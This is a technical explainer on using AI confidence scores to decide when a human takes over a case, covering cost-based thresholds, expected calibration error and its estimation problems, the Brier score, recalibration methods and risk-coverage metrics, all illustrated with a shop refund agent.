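# Measuring whether a model's confidence is fit to decide when a human takes over

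## How does a confidence score decide when a human takes over?

Many AI systems settle routine cases on their own and pass the rest to a person. The split often depends on a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that the system attaches to an answer. A higher score should mean the answer is more likely to be right. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold. If the score reaches it, the system acts; otherwise a human takes over. Passing the case on is called a handoff, or in some research papers, deferral or escalation.

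Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI agent that order 1182 arrived damaged, and sends two photos. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to explain its decision model, a kind of AI model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. In the sample output, the model gives 0.64 to a refund, 0.21 to a replacement, 0.11 to escalating the case and 0.04 to asking for more information. Its answer is the most probable option, a refund, with a confidence of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent issues the refund, but with a threshold of 0.8, it passes the case to a member of staff. Commercial products work this way too. In *Which AI Tools Auto-Approve Ecommerce Refunds and Escalate Only Exceptions?*, the vendor Fini describes a refund agent with a threshold that the shop can set and a staff queue for every case below it.

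The system accepts a case when its confidence reaches the threshold, and no human checks that case. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases. On one public benchmark, the GLiDE model gets 81.5% of its answers right. If an operator accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, coverage drops to 56% and selective risk to 2.6%.

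An agent usually takes several actions per case. To settle order 1182, it might look up the purchase, inspect the photos, read the returns policy, issue the payment and write to the customer. A step is one action and its result, and a run is the whole sequence of steps (many papers call it a trajectory). Confidence can apply to a step or to a run. A success forecast is an estimate, made during the run, of the probability that the whole task will succeed. Forecasts matter because, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a score on the final step comes too late to prevent anything.

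In May 2024, the Chinese shopping site Taobao began handing customer chats from an AI agent to a human partway through. According to Tuck's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an algorithm monitored live chats and flagged those with a raised risk of failure, which a human then took over and finished. Staff could also step in unprompted, and an earlier filter kept more than 90% of chats away from the AI agent altogether. A risk or confidence score is typically only one of several reasons a human handles a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that hands over when the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, the next action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. Under this rule, a shop that counted payments as irreversible would send order 1182 to a person even at a confidence of 0.999.

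### Where the number comes from

A decision model produces its probabilities directly. Developers using an ordinary language model have to get a confidence score another way, and the methods differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require.

One way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write one, such as "90%", next to its answer. This works with any model and adds almost nothing to the cost. However, Lin and colleagues note that models tend to state high, round numbers and are right less often than those numbers imply.

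Developers can also derive a confidence score from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one. Developers can combine these probabilities over an answer, or show the model its own answer and read off the probability it gives to the word "True". Both methods require access to the probabilities, which an operator who receives only the model's text does not have.

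A third source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated samples. If the agent considers order 1182 ten times and chooses a refund eight times, its confidence is 0.8, but sampling ten times takes ten times the computation. The count has to group answers by meaning, since "refund the customer" and "send the money back" are the same answer. Grouping actions is harder, because differently worded database queries may fetch the same record, and identical queries may return different results if the database changes between them.

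Finally, developers can train a separate predictor to estimate whether the model is right. One common form is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Probes take little enough compute to run at every step, but they need access to those activations and usually need labelled training examples.

A stated confidence of 0.9 and a vote of nine samples out of ten come from different procedures, so the two methods can give different scores for the same answer. A threshold that works for one may be badly wrong for the other.

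### Handoff and abstention

For order 1182, escalation was one of the model's options, with a probability of 0.11. If it had ranked highest, the model would have abstained by answering "I don't know" or "not for me". Models learn to abstain in training. A threshold handoff happens outside the model, after it has answered, and the operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining the model. The two methods can give different results. The model's answer for order 1182 is a refund, but any threshold above 0.64 sends the case to a person. An application can use both methods, as Allahyar and colleagues explain. It accepts an "I don't know" when the model selects one and applies the threshold to the remaining answers.

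An abstention brings in a human only if the case is also escalated. Otherwise, the customer with the broken parcel would get no decision. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) connects the two steps. An agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence declares an abstention and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a policy conflict. Coordinating software then records the abstention and escalates the case to the right person or group.

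### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that an error in an accepted case costs the shop L, that a human review costs r, and that the reviewer is always right. The agent's answer has probability p of being correct. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If a human takes the case, the cost is r, whatever the agent would have done. The agent should act when

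(1 − p)L ≤ r, that is, when p ≥ 1 − r/L.

Let a wrong refund cost $500 and a review $10. Then r/L is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. At a confidence of 0.97 the expected loss from acting is $15, so a $10 review pays for itself. At 0.99 the expected loss is $5, and it does not. Order 1182, at 0.64, carries an expected loss of $180. (Real reviewers make mistakes. For a decision at the end of a run, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 in the formula with the helper's own probability of being right.)

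Researchers usually credit this rule to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the reading of deteriorated print as a problem of minimising expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting a character and the general relation between errors and rejections. A few months later, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) stated the rule for two classes, which is to reject when the probability of the more probable class falls below a threshold set by the relative losses from error and rejection. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives the version with L and r, for AI agents that can call on a human, as a theorem.

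The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a mistake. If a wrong refund costs $20 instead of $500, the same $10 review gives a threshold of 0.5, so a shop that uses one threshold for its whole catalogue will review too many cheap orders or too few expensive ones. Mistakes on a single order can also differ in cost, since refusing a legitimate refund may lose a customer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which each possible mistake has its own cost. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and hands over to a person if that loss exceeds the cost of a review.

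A threshold that sounds strict can still be far too low. With the shop's costs and GLiDE's benchmark results at a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts 560 of 1,000 cases and gets about 15 of them wrong, which costs about $7,300. Reviewing the other 440 costs $4,400. The total is about $11,700, more than the $10,000 it would cost to have a person check all 1,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raises the total much further. Although 95% of all accepted answers would be right, only about 84% would be right among the added cases, those scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 (working back from the published figures). Accepting each added case saves a $10 review but adds about $80 of expected loss.

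The derivation also treats a case as a single decision. Lin and colleagues stress that thresholding is optimal in a one-step setting, but that two moments in a run can carry the same risk of failure and still call for different treatment. For example, an agent may be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong customer, but it can undo only the first mistake.

Instead of setting a threshold, operators could let a language model weigh the costs itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, all weaker than the best of late 2026, on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy, and after predicting, the model chose whether to act or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. When the prompt didn't mention costs, this was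 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. When the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the right threshold at 0.75, GPT-5-mini made the cost-optimal choice 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%. More reasoning raised that to 87.1%.

Training on worked examples of the cost calculation brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100% correct choices. Without the hint, the model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure it used for p, usually too high. At the same cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

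### What the rule needs from the score

The formula compares p with 0.98, so it works only if 98 in 100 answers given a confidence of 0.98 are right. This agreement between confidence and frequency is called calibration. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a system overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold by that amount. If the refund agent overstates by 0.05, it acts on cases whose true probability is 0.93, with an expected loss of $35 each, to avoid a $10 review.

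Some calibration errors matter more than others. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 and at 0.96. If the refund agent reports 0.70 where the truth is 0.40, the error does no harm because a human gets the case either way. Reporting 0.99 where the truth is 0.95 is a smaller error, but it is expensive if the agent's threshold lies between those two values, because the agent then handles a case that should have gone to a human.

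An operator who distrusts the confidence scores as probabilities can instead choose the threshold from past cases with known right answers. The operator sorts those cases by confidence, adds up the cost of errors and reviews at every possible threshold, and keeps the cheapest. Franc and colleagues prove that the scores then don't need to be calibrated and only have to put cases in the right order of expected loss. Scores that all fall between 0.50 and 0.60 would work, as long as cases at 0.58 really are safer than cases at 0.55. The same ordering is enough for an operator who cannot put a price on an angry customer. That operator can fix the highest tolerable selective risk and accept as many cases as possible, or fix the coverage that staffing requires and seek the lowest selective risk. Franc and colleagues show that all these goals lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on expected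 loss, and differ only in where they set it.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, fitted a threshold in this way for JEV, a cheap decision model that compares pairs of AI-written answers. The system handed cases to a stronger model, GPT-6, instead of a person. On 1,610 new pairs, it handed over 31%, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

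No threshold works well if the scores don't rank correct answers above errors. Suppose a refund agent is right in 90% of cases and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every case. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers, so the shop must accept everything or review everything. A single threshold can also fail when calibration differs between kinds of case. If the agent is overconfident on refunds and underconfident on replacements, the threshold will be too lenient for refunds and too strict for replacements. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

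A useful score therefore has to put the errors below the threshold, and JEV's largely does. Across 4,850 benchmark items, Li and colleagues found that its verdicts were right 94.7% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 or more and 67.7% of the time below that. But because far more items were above the threshold, about 200 of its roughly 550 errors were too, and these would not have gone to a second judge. Most of those 200 came from a set of factual questions with unreliable labels. When a human checked 240 of that set's answers, only 10 of JEV's 30 apparent errors turned out to be real.

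## What does expected calibration error measure, and what does it miss?

The cost rule for handoffs needs calibrated confidence. Researchers usually check calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

To calculate it, an evaluator needs a set of answers, the confidence of each, and a record of which were right. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width. For each bin b, acc is the share of correct answers and conf is the mean confidence. ECE averages the gap between the two, and each bin counts in proportion to its size:

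ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and n is the total. Suppose the refund agent gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of them are correct. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 are correct. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.8, so its gap is 0.1. The second has no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, so confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average.

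The same bins give a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. ECE doesn't distinguish between the two. If all 50 answers at 0.9 had been correct, ECE would still be 0.05, but the shop would have needless reviews instead of wrong refunds.

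Some models give a probability to every option, as GLiDE does for a refund, a replacement and so on. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes top-label ECE, which uses only the probability of the chosen option, from class-wise ECE, which averages the error over all options. Top-label ECE is the relevant measure here because a handoff threshold applies to the chosen option.

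### Estimating ECE from a sample

The true ECE compares each confidence value with the real frequency of correct answers at exactly that value. An evaluator may never see a score such as 0.8731 twice, and so pools neighbouring values into bins. Pooling can make the estimate too low, and small samples can make it too high.

Grouping answers with different confidence levels in one bin lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Suppose an agent gets 40 of 50 answers right when its confidence is 0.9, and 35 of 50 right when its confidence is 0.6. It is overconfident by 0.1 in the first group and underconfident by 0.1 in the second, so its ECE is 0.1. If one wide bin holds all 100 answers, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and the measured ECE is 0. Zhou and colleagues restate the result that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the true ECE.

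With limited data, chance inflates ECE. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 20 answers at 0.8 confidence, 16 correct answers would produce a gap of 0, but 14 or 18 would be unremarkable. The expected gap is about 0.07, compared with 0.007 for 2,000 answers. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, a bin with more correct answers than expected doesn't offset one with fewer. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a million samples of 200 answers each from a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that ECE was regularly large with the usual 15 bins. Narrower bins reduce cancellation within bins but leave fewer answers in each, so the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

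The bias also distorts comparisons because its size can differ between models, as Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. When Roelofs and colleagues used standard ECE to choose among three ways of correcting confidence scores, they chose the best one for only three of ten image classifiers.

Several other estimators reduce the problem. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so none is nearly empty, and Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased than equal-width bins. Debiased estimators subtract the part of the gap that chance would produce, which Kumar, Liang and Ma approximate by simulating random fluctuations. Kernel estimators use no bins. They compute accuracy around each confidence value as a weighted average, giving the most weight to answers with similar confidence, but the evaluator still has to choose how wide a range of confidence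 counts as similar.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. Most methods that fit the accuracy curve and measure the gap on the same answers overestimated the error in 69–98% of trials. The new method, V-ECE, fits a correction on one part of the data and measures how much it helps on another part. It tends to underestimate the error, and its variants overestimated it in only 13–34% of trials. But ordinary ECE with equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE, so switching to equal-mass bins may be enough for measuring top-label ECE.

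No estimator works for every possible pattern of scores. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) starts from a forecast of 0.75 for every answer, which is right 75% of the time and so has an ECE of 0. If the score instead drops to 0.7499 for every correct answer and rises to 0.7501 for every wrong one, the true ECE jumps to 0.375, because answers at 0.7499 are always correct and those at 0.7501 never are. Any practical bin holds both scores, so it still shows a gap of almost 0. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that every estimator of the squared version of ECE is wrong by a fixed amount for some pattern of outcomes, however large the sample. Such patterns are extremely jagged, and ordinary classifiers rarely produce them.

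### What a low ECE can hide

In the first example, the agent was right on 70 of 100 answers. If it reported 0.7 for every answer, its ECE would fall from 0.05 to 0, but no threshold could separate the better group of answers from the worse one. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes this constant forecast as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier.

A low ECE can also hide rare but large errors. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 orders, 100 of which are for a new kind of gift card. It reports a confidence of 0.99 on each of those 100 but gets only 49 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5, but it affects only 1% of the orders, so it adds just 0.005 to the ECE. With a threshold of 0.98, the agent accepts all 100 orders. The 51 wrong refunds cost $25,500 at $500 each, while reviewing the 100 orders would have cost $1,000.

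*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, where large errors matter most. It is noisy because a bin with three answers can have a huge gap by chance. It can also miss the miscalibration on the gift card answers. If 3,900 well-calibrated answers also score 0.99, the gap in that bin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0125.

The ECE can be 0 even when the confidence is wrong for every kind of order. Suppose the agent gives 0.95 to two equally common kinds, and is right on 100% of damaged parcels and 90% of late ones. It is right on 95% overall, so the ECE is 0, and changing the bins would not reveal the error because every order has the same score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call this error grouping loss in *Beyond calibration*. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same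 confidence. Here each kind of order is 0.05 away from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. Their example is a cancer-risk score of 0.6 that is correct on average but covers one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do.

The cost of this hidden difference depends on the threshold. If a wrong refund costs $150 and a review costs $10, the threshold is about 0.93 and the agent accepts both kinds of order. The expected loss on each late parcel is then $15, which is $5 more than a review costs. With a threshold of 0.8, accepting both would be correct and the difference would cost nothing. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that a given amount of grouping loss does the most damage when the average accuracy of the pooled cases is at the threshold.

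Perez-Lebel and colleagues look for such groups by taking cases with similar confidence, splitting them by their other features and comparing accuracy across the parts. This gives a lower bound on grouping loss, since a finer split might reveal more. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, particularly on data unlike the training data.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, often reported alongside ECE, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true probability of being right.

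Lin and colleagues describe a way to split the score into three parts, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and it is 0 under perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence value and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when the score separates easy cases from hard ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. The table shows all three terms for the first example and for two alternative scores for the same 100 answers.

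| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.200 |

ECE measures only the reliability part of the Brier score, using absolute instead of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. The constant forecast and the corrected score both get a perfect ECE, even though the constant forecast ranks last on the Brier score.

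Grouping loss also raises the Brier score. If the agent gave damaged parcels 1.0 and late parcels 0.9 instead of 0.95 for both, its Brier score would fall from 0.0475 to 0.045. The difference, 0.0025, is the grouping loss. But an evaluator can't tell from the score alone that this improvement is available. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a Brier score of 0.15 could be the best possible result on a hard task or a poor result on an easy one.

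Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on how often the agent is right. A forecast that always gives the agent's overall accuracy scores 0.21 where the agent is right 70% of the time and 0.0475 where it is right 95% of the time. Comparisons make more sense when every model answers the same questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 leading language models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable, and asked for a confidence with each answer. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence.

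### What recalibration can repair

Changing the first group's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 is an example of recalibration. Developers fit a correction on held-out cases with known answers and apply it to new scores, without retraining the model.

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits, the raw scores it computes for each option before producing probabilities, by a single number, T. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) gives the usual method, which is to choose the T that makes the correct answers in the held-out set most probable. With two options and T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75. Because the same T applies to every case, the correction can be too crude. A T of about 1.58 would lower 0.9 to 0.8, as the example requires, but it would also lower 0.6 to 0.56, even though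 0.6 was already well calibrated.

Platt scaling takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by one adjustable number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. Multiplying by 0.55 and adding 0.18 maps a confidence of 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves 0.6 unchanged.

Isotonic regression sorts the held-out cases by confidence and finds the values that best fit the outcomes, subject to the rule that the values never fall as confidence rises. Where accuracy dips, it merges neighbouring cases and gives them the same value. Because it uses no fixed formula, it fits many shapes of error, but with few cases it also fits noise.

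In nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, *CalArena* found that smooth corrections generally beat binning. Binning did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse, so an evaluator who looked only at ECE would have picked the wrong method. Perez-Lebel and colleagues judged recalibration methods by the losses from the resulting decisions, using 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds, and found that isotonic regression gave the largest gains. Neither study tested handoffs by a language-model agent.

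All of these methods also depend on the labels. Dogah recalibrated small language models on majority labels and then compared their probabilities with the judgements of 100 people per example, who often disagreed with each other. The models needed much more smoothing to match those judgements than to match the majority labels. A shop whose staff disagree about borderline refunds could have the same problem.

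A correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve ranking quality. AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. In the example it is 0.62, whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.8 and 0.6. Without the correction, the shop could still accept any set of cases that the correction allows, by moving the threshold instead. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that correcting the scores and moving the threshold lead to the same decisions when accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Isotonic regression can make the ranking slightly worse, because it turns some different scores into ties.

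Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are more than two options. It never changes which option ranks first within a case, but it can change how cases rank against each other, because the corrected confidence depends on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose the top answer in one case has a probability of 0.52 and its two rivals have 0.24 each, while the top answer in another case has 0.51 and its only rival has 0.49. At T = 2, the first answer drops to 0.42 and the second only to 0.505, so the second case now ranks higher.

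A system needs information beyond the score to separate cases that have the same score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested a correction that replaces each score with the accuracy observed among similar cases with that score. It would give damaged parcels 1.0 and late parcels 0.9.

### The case for ECE

ECE is easy to interpret and takes little computation. On any task, a value of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points between confidence and accuracy, although comparisons are fair only with similar bins and sample sizes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE needs only a confidence and a correctness judgement for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. Yet they reviewed public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

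ECE also limits the extra cost of relying on a miscalibrated score. Let p be the reported confidence, c the real frequency of correct answers at that confidence, and t the threshold 1 − r/L from the cost rule. Miscalibration changes the decision only if p and c lie on opposite sides of t, and the wrong decision then costs an extra L × |c − t| per case. Since t lies between p and c, this is at most L × |c − p|. Averaged over all cases, the extra cost is at most L × ECE. Rossellini and colleagues prove this bound for every threshold.

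At $500 per error, an ECE of 0.005 limits the extra cost to $2.50 per order, or $25,000 for 10,000 orders. The gift cards come close to that limit, since accepting them costs $24,500 more than reviewing them. When errors are expensive, even an ECE that looks negligible can allow a large extra cost. An ECE of 0.05 only keeps the extra cost below $25 per order, which doesn't help a shop that could review every order for $10.

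The actual loss is often far below the limit. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which the ECE is 0.2 and the decision maker loses nothing. The agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 has an ECE of 0.05, but with a threshold of 0.98 there is also no loss, because a human gets every case both before and after recalibration.

The guarantee also applies to the true ECE, which the binned estimate may understate. Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that evaluators can estimate more reliably, the cutoff calibration error. For every possible range of confidence, evaluators find the difference between the sum of the confidences and the number of correct answers in that range, then divide it by the total number of cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest result, ignoring sign. The shop could save at most 2L times this value with any correction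 that preserves the order of the scores. For the agent whose errors cancelled out in one wide bin, the cutoff calibration error is 0.05.

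## What do risk-coverage curves show that calibration error does not?

A model that reports the same confidence for every input can have a perfect ECE, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which inputs a human should take over. A risk-coverage curve shows this problem by plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold an operator could choose.

### How to build a curve

An evaluator needs n cases with known right answers. Let s_i be the confidence in case i, and let e_i be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a threshold t,

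coverage(t) = (number of cases with s_i ≥ t) / n

selective risk(t) = (sum of e_i over cases with s_i ≥ t) / (number of cases with s_i ≥ t)

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the general form, in which e_i can be any measure of loss. If no case reaches the threshold, the selective risk is 0/0. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which compares confidence scores for an image classifier, leaves the value undefined. Counting it as zero would make a system that never acts look perfect.

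To draw the curve, the evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. Suppose the refund agent handles ten orders and makes one mistake, on the order with the fifth-highest confidence. The selective risk is 0 for the first four orders and rises to 1/5 at the fifth. The other five are correct, so the risk falls to 1/6, then 1/7, and ends at 1/10. A useful score keeps the curve low until the coverage is high. A score unrelated to correctness gives, on average, a flat line at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, uses this line as its baseline.

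A confidence threshold must accept or reject all cases with the same confidence together. The agent in the last section gave 50 answers at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, so its curve has two points: 20% risk at half coverage and 30% risk at full coverage. Recalibrating 0.9 to 0.8 moves neither point. Reporting 0.7 for every answer removes the point at half coverage, so the shop can no longer accept only the safer half.

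A model's accuracy limits how low its risk-coverage curve can go. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and its answers are accepted on a share c, at most p/c of the accepted answers can be right. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight small language models on patient records and found that none put the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. At 10% coverage of those cases, the selective risk would be at least 54% even if the confidence score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

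### A curve from October 2026

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a language model to read reports of randomised medical trials. Each question names a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, and the model says whether the outcome rose significantly, fell significantly or showed no significant difference. Li wanted to know how many answers a person summarising the evidence could accept without checking. Three points on the curve for the 1,218 test questions are:

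| Answers accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 427 | 35% | 0 | 0% |
| 975 | 80% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 1,218 | 100% | 89 | 7.3% |

The errors are heavily concentrated at the bottom. The least confident fifth of the answers contains 64 of the 89 errors, so a person who checked only those 243 answers would see 72% of the mistakes. The model's ECE, 0.017, carries no information about this. (Li computed no interval for the points on the curve, and finding no errors in 427 answers doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.)

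The counts are enough to compare policies by cost. Each check costs the refund shop $10, and each accepted error costs $500. Accepting the top 427 answers and checking the rest costs $7,910. Accepting 975 costs $14,930, which is more than the $12,180 cost of checking everything. If an error costs only $50, accepting 975 is the cheapest of the three options, at $3,680.

As in the GLiDE example, the choice depends on the error rate among the added answers, which must stay below 2% in the expensive case and 20% in the cheap one. That rate is 4.6% for the 548 answers between the first two points and 26% for the last 243. The selective risk at 80% coverage is only 2.6% because the average includes the 427 error-free answers.

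### Four ways to reduce the curve to a number

Researchers who compare many models or scores usually want one number for each. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. It is the average selective risk over every possible number of accepted cases:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the k most confident cases) / k, for k from 1 to n

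A lower AURC is better. With ten orders and a mistake in fifth place, the first four terms are 0 and the rest are 1/5, 1/6 and so on to 1/10, which gives an AURC of 0.085. If the mistake is in first place, it counts in all ten terms and the AURC is 0.293. If it is in last place, it counts only once, as 1/10, and the AURC is 0.010.

A model that makes many errors has a high AURC even if it ranks every correct answer above every error. Geifman and colleagues therefore defined the excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of such a perfect ranking of the same answers. For an overall error rate r, a perfect ranking has an AURC of approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). In their example, an image classifier that is wrong on 29% of its test images has a selective risk of about 6% at half coverage. A perfect ranking would keep the risk at 0 up to 71% coverage and have an AURC of 0.048. For Li's model,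 the AURC is 0.0128 and the excess is 0.0100, so most of the AURC comes from errors that rank above correct answers.

The AUROC from the last section is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Papers often call it failure AUROC, to distinguish it from the AUROC of a classifier's own yes-or-no decisions. It measures only ranking quality, so an agent with 10 errors in 1,000 cases can have the same failure AUROC as one with 300. This is a reason to report it next to the area under the risk-coverage curve, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) does.

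The newest of the four measures comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of *all* cases instead of the number of accepted ones. At 80% coverage, Li's model has a selective risk of 25/975, or 2.6%, and a generalized risk of 25/1,218, or 2.1%. The area under the generalized curve is the AUGRC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case is both wrong and accepted when the coverage is also chosen at random. Traub and colleagues show that it depends only on the accuracy a and the failure AUROC:

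AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and a random ranking gives ½(1 − a). For Li's model, these two values are 0.003 and 0.037. The model's AUGRC is 0.0105, which implies a failure AUROC of about 0.88. When two scores rank the same answers, the one with the higher failure AUROC always has the lower AUGRC.

For ten cases with one error, the four measures are:

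| Place of the error by confidence | AURC | Excess AURC | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The AUGRC values here average the generalized risk after each accepted case. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, instead connects the points with straight lines, which gives 0.095, 0.055 and 0.005, exactly matching the formula. The difference between the two methods shrinks as the number of cases grows, but Kuboyama notes that it can change which of two models scores better.

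Software for AURC has had larger inconsistencies. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes one program that accepted tied cases one by one in arbitrary order, which added noise. Another program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that any threshold could reach. This favoured scores with many ties at the top, because their risk was zero over a wider range of coverage. Gogulapati and Kuboyama both avoid the problem by averaging over all orders of the tied cases.

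### The objection to AURC

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds. It should depend on both accuracy and ranking quality, and it should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same. It should penalise a bad ranking in proportion to the number of swaps needed to correct it. It should also work with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities, and with measures of error other than right or wrong. They find that AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC does not reflect accuracy, and the Brier score mixes ranking with calibration and works only with probabilities.

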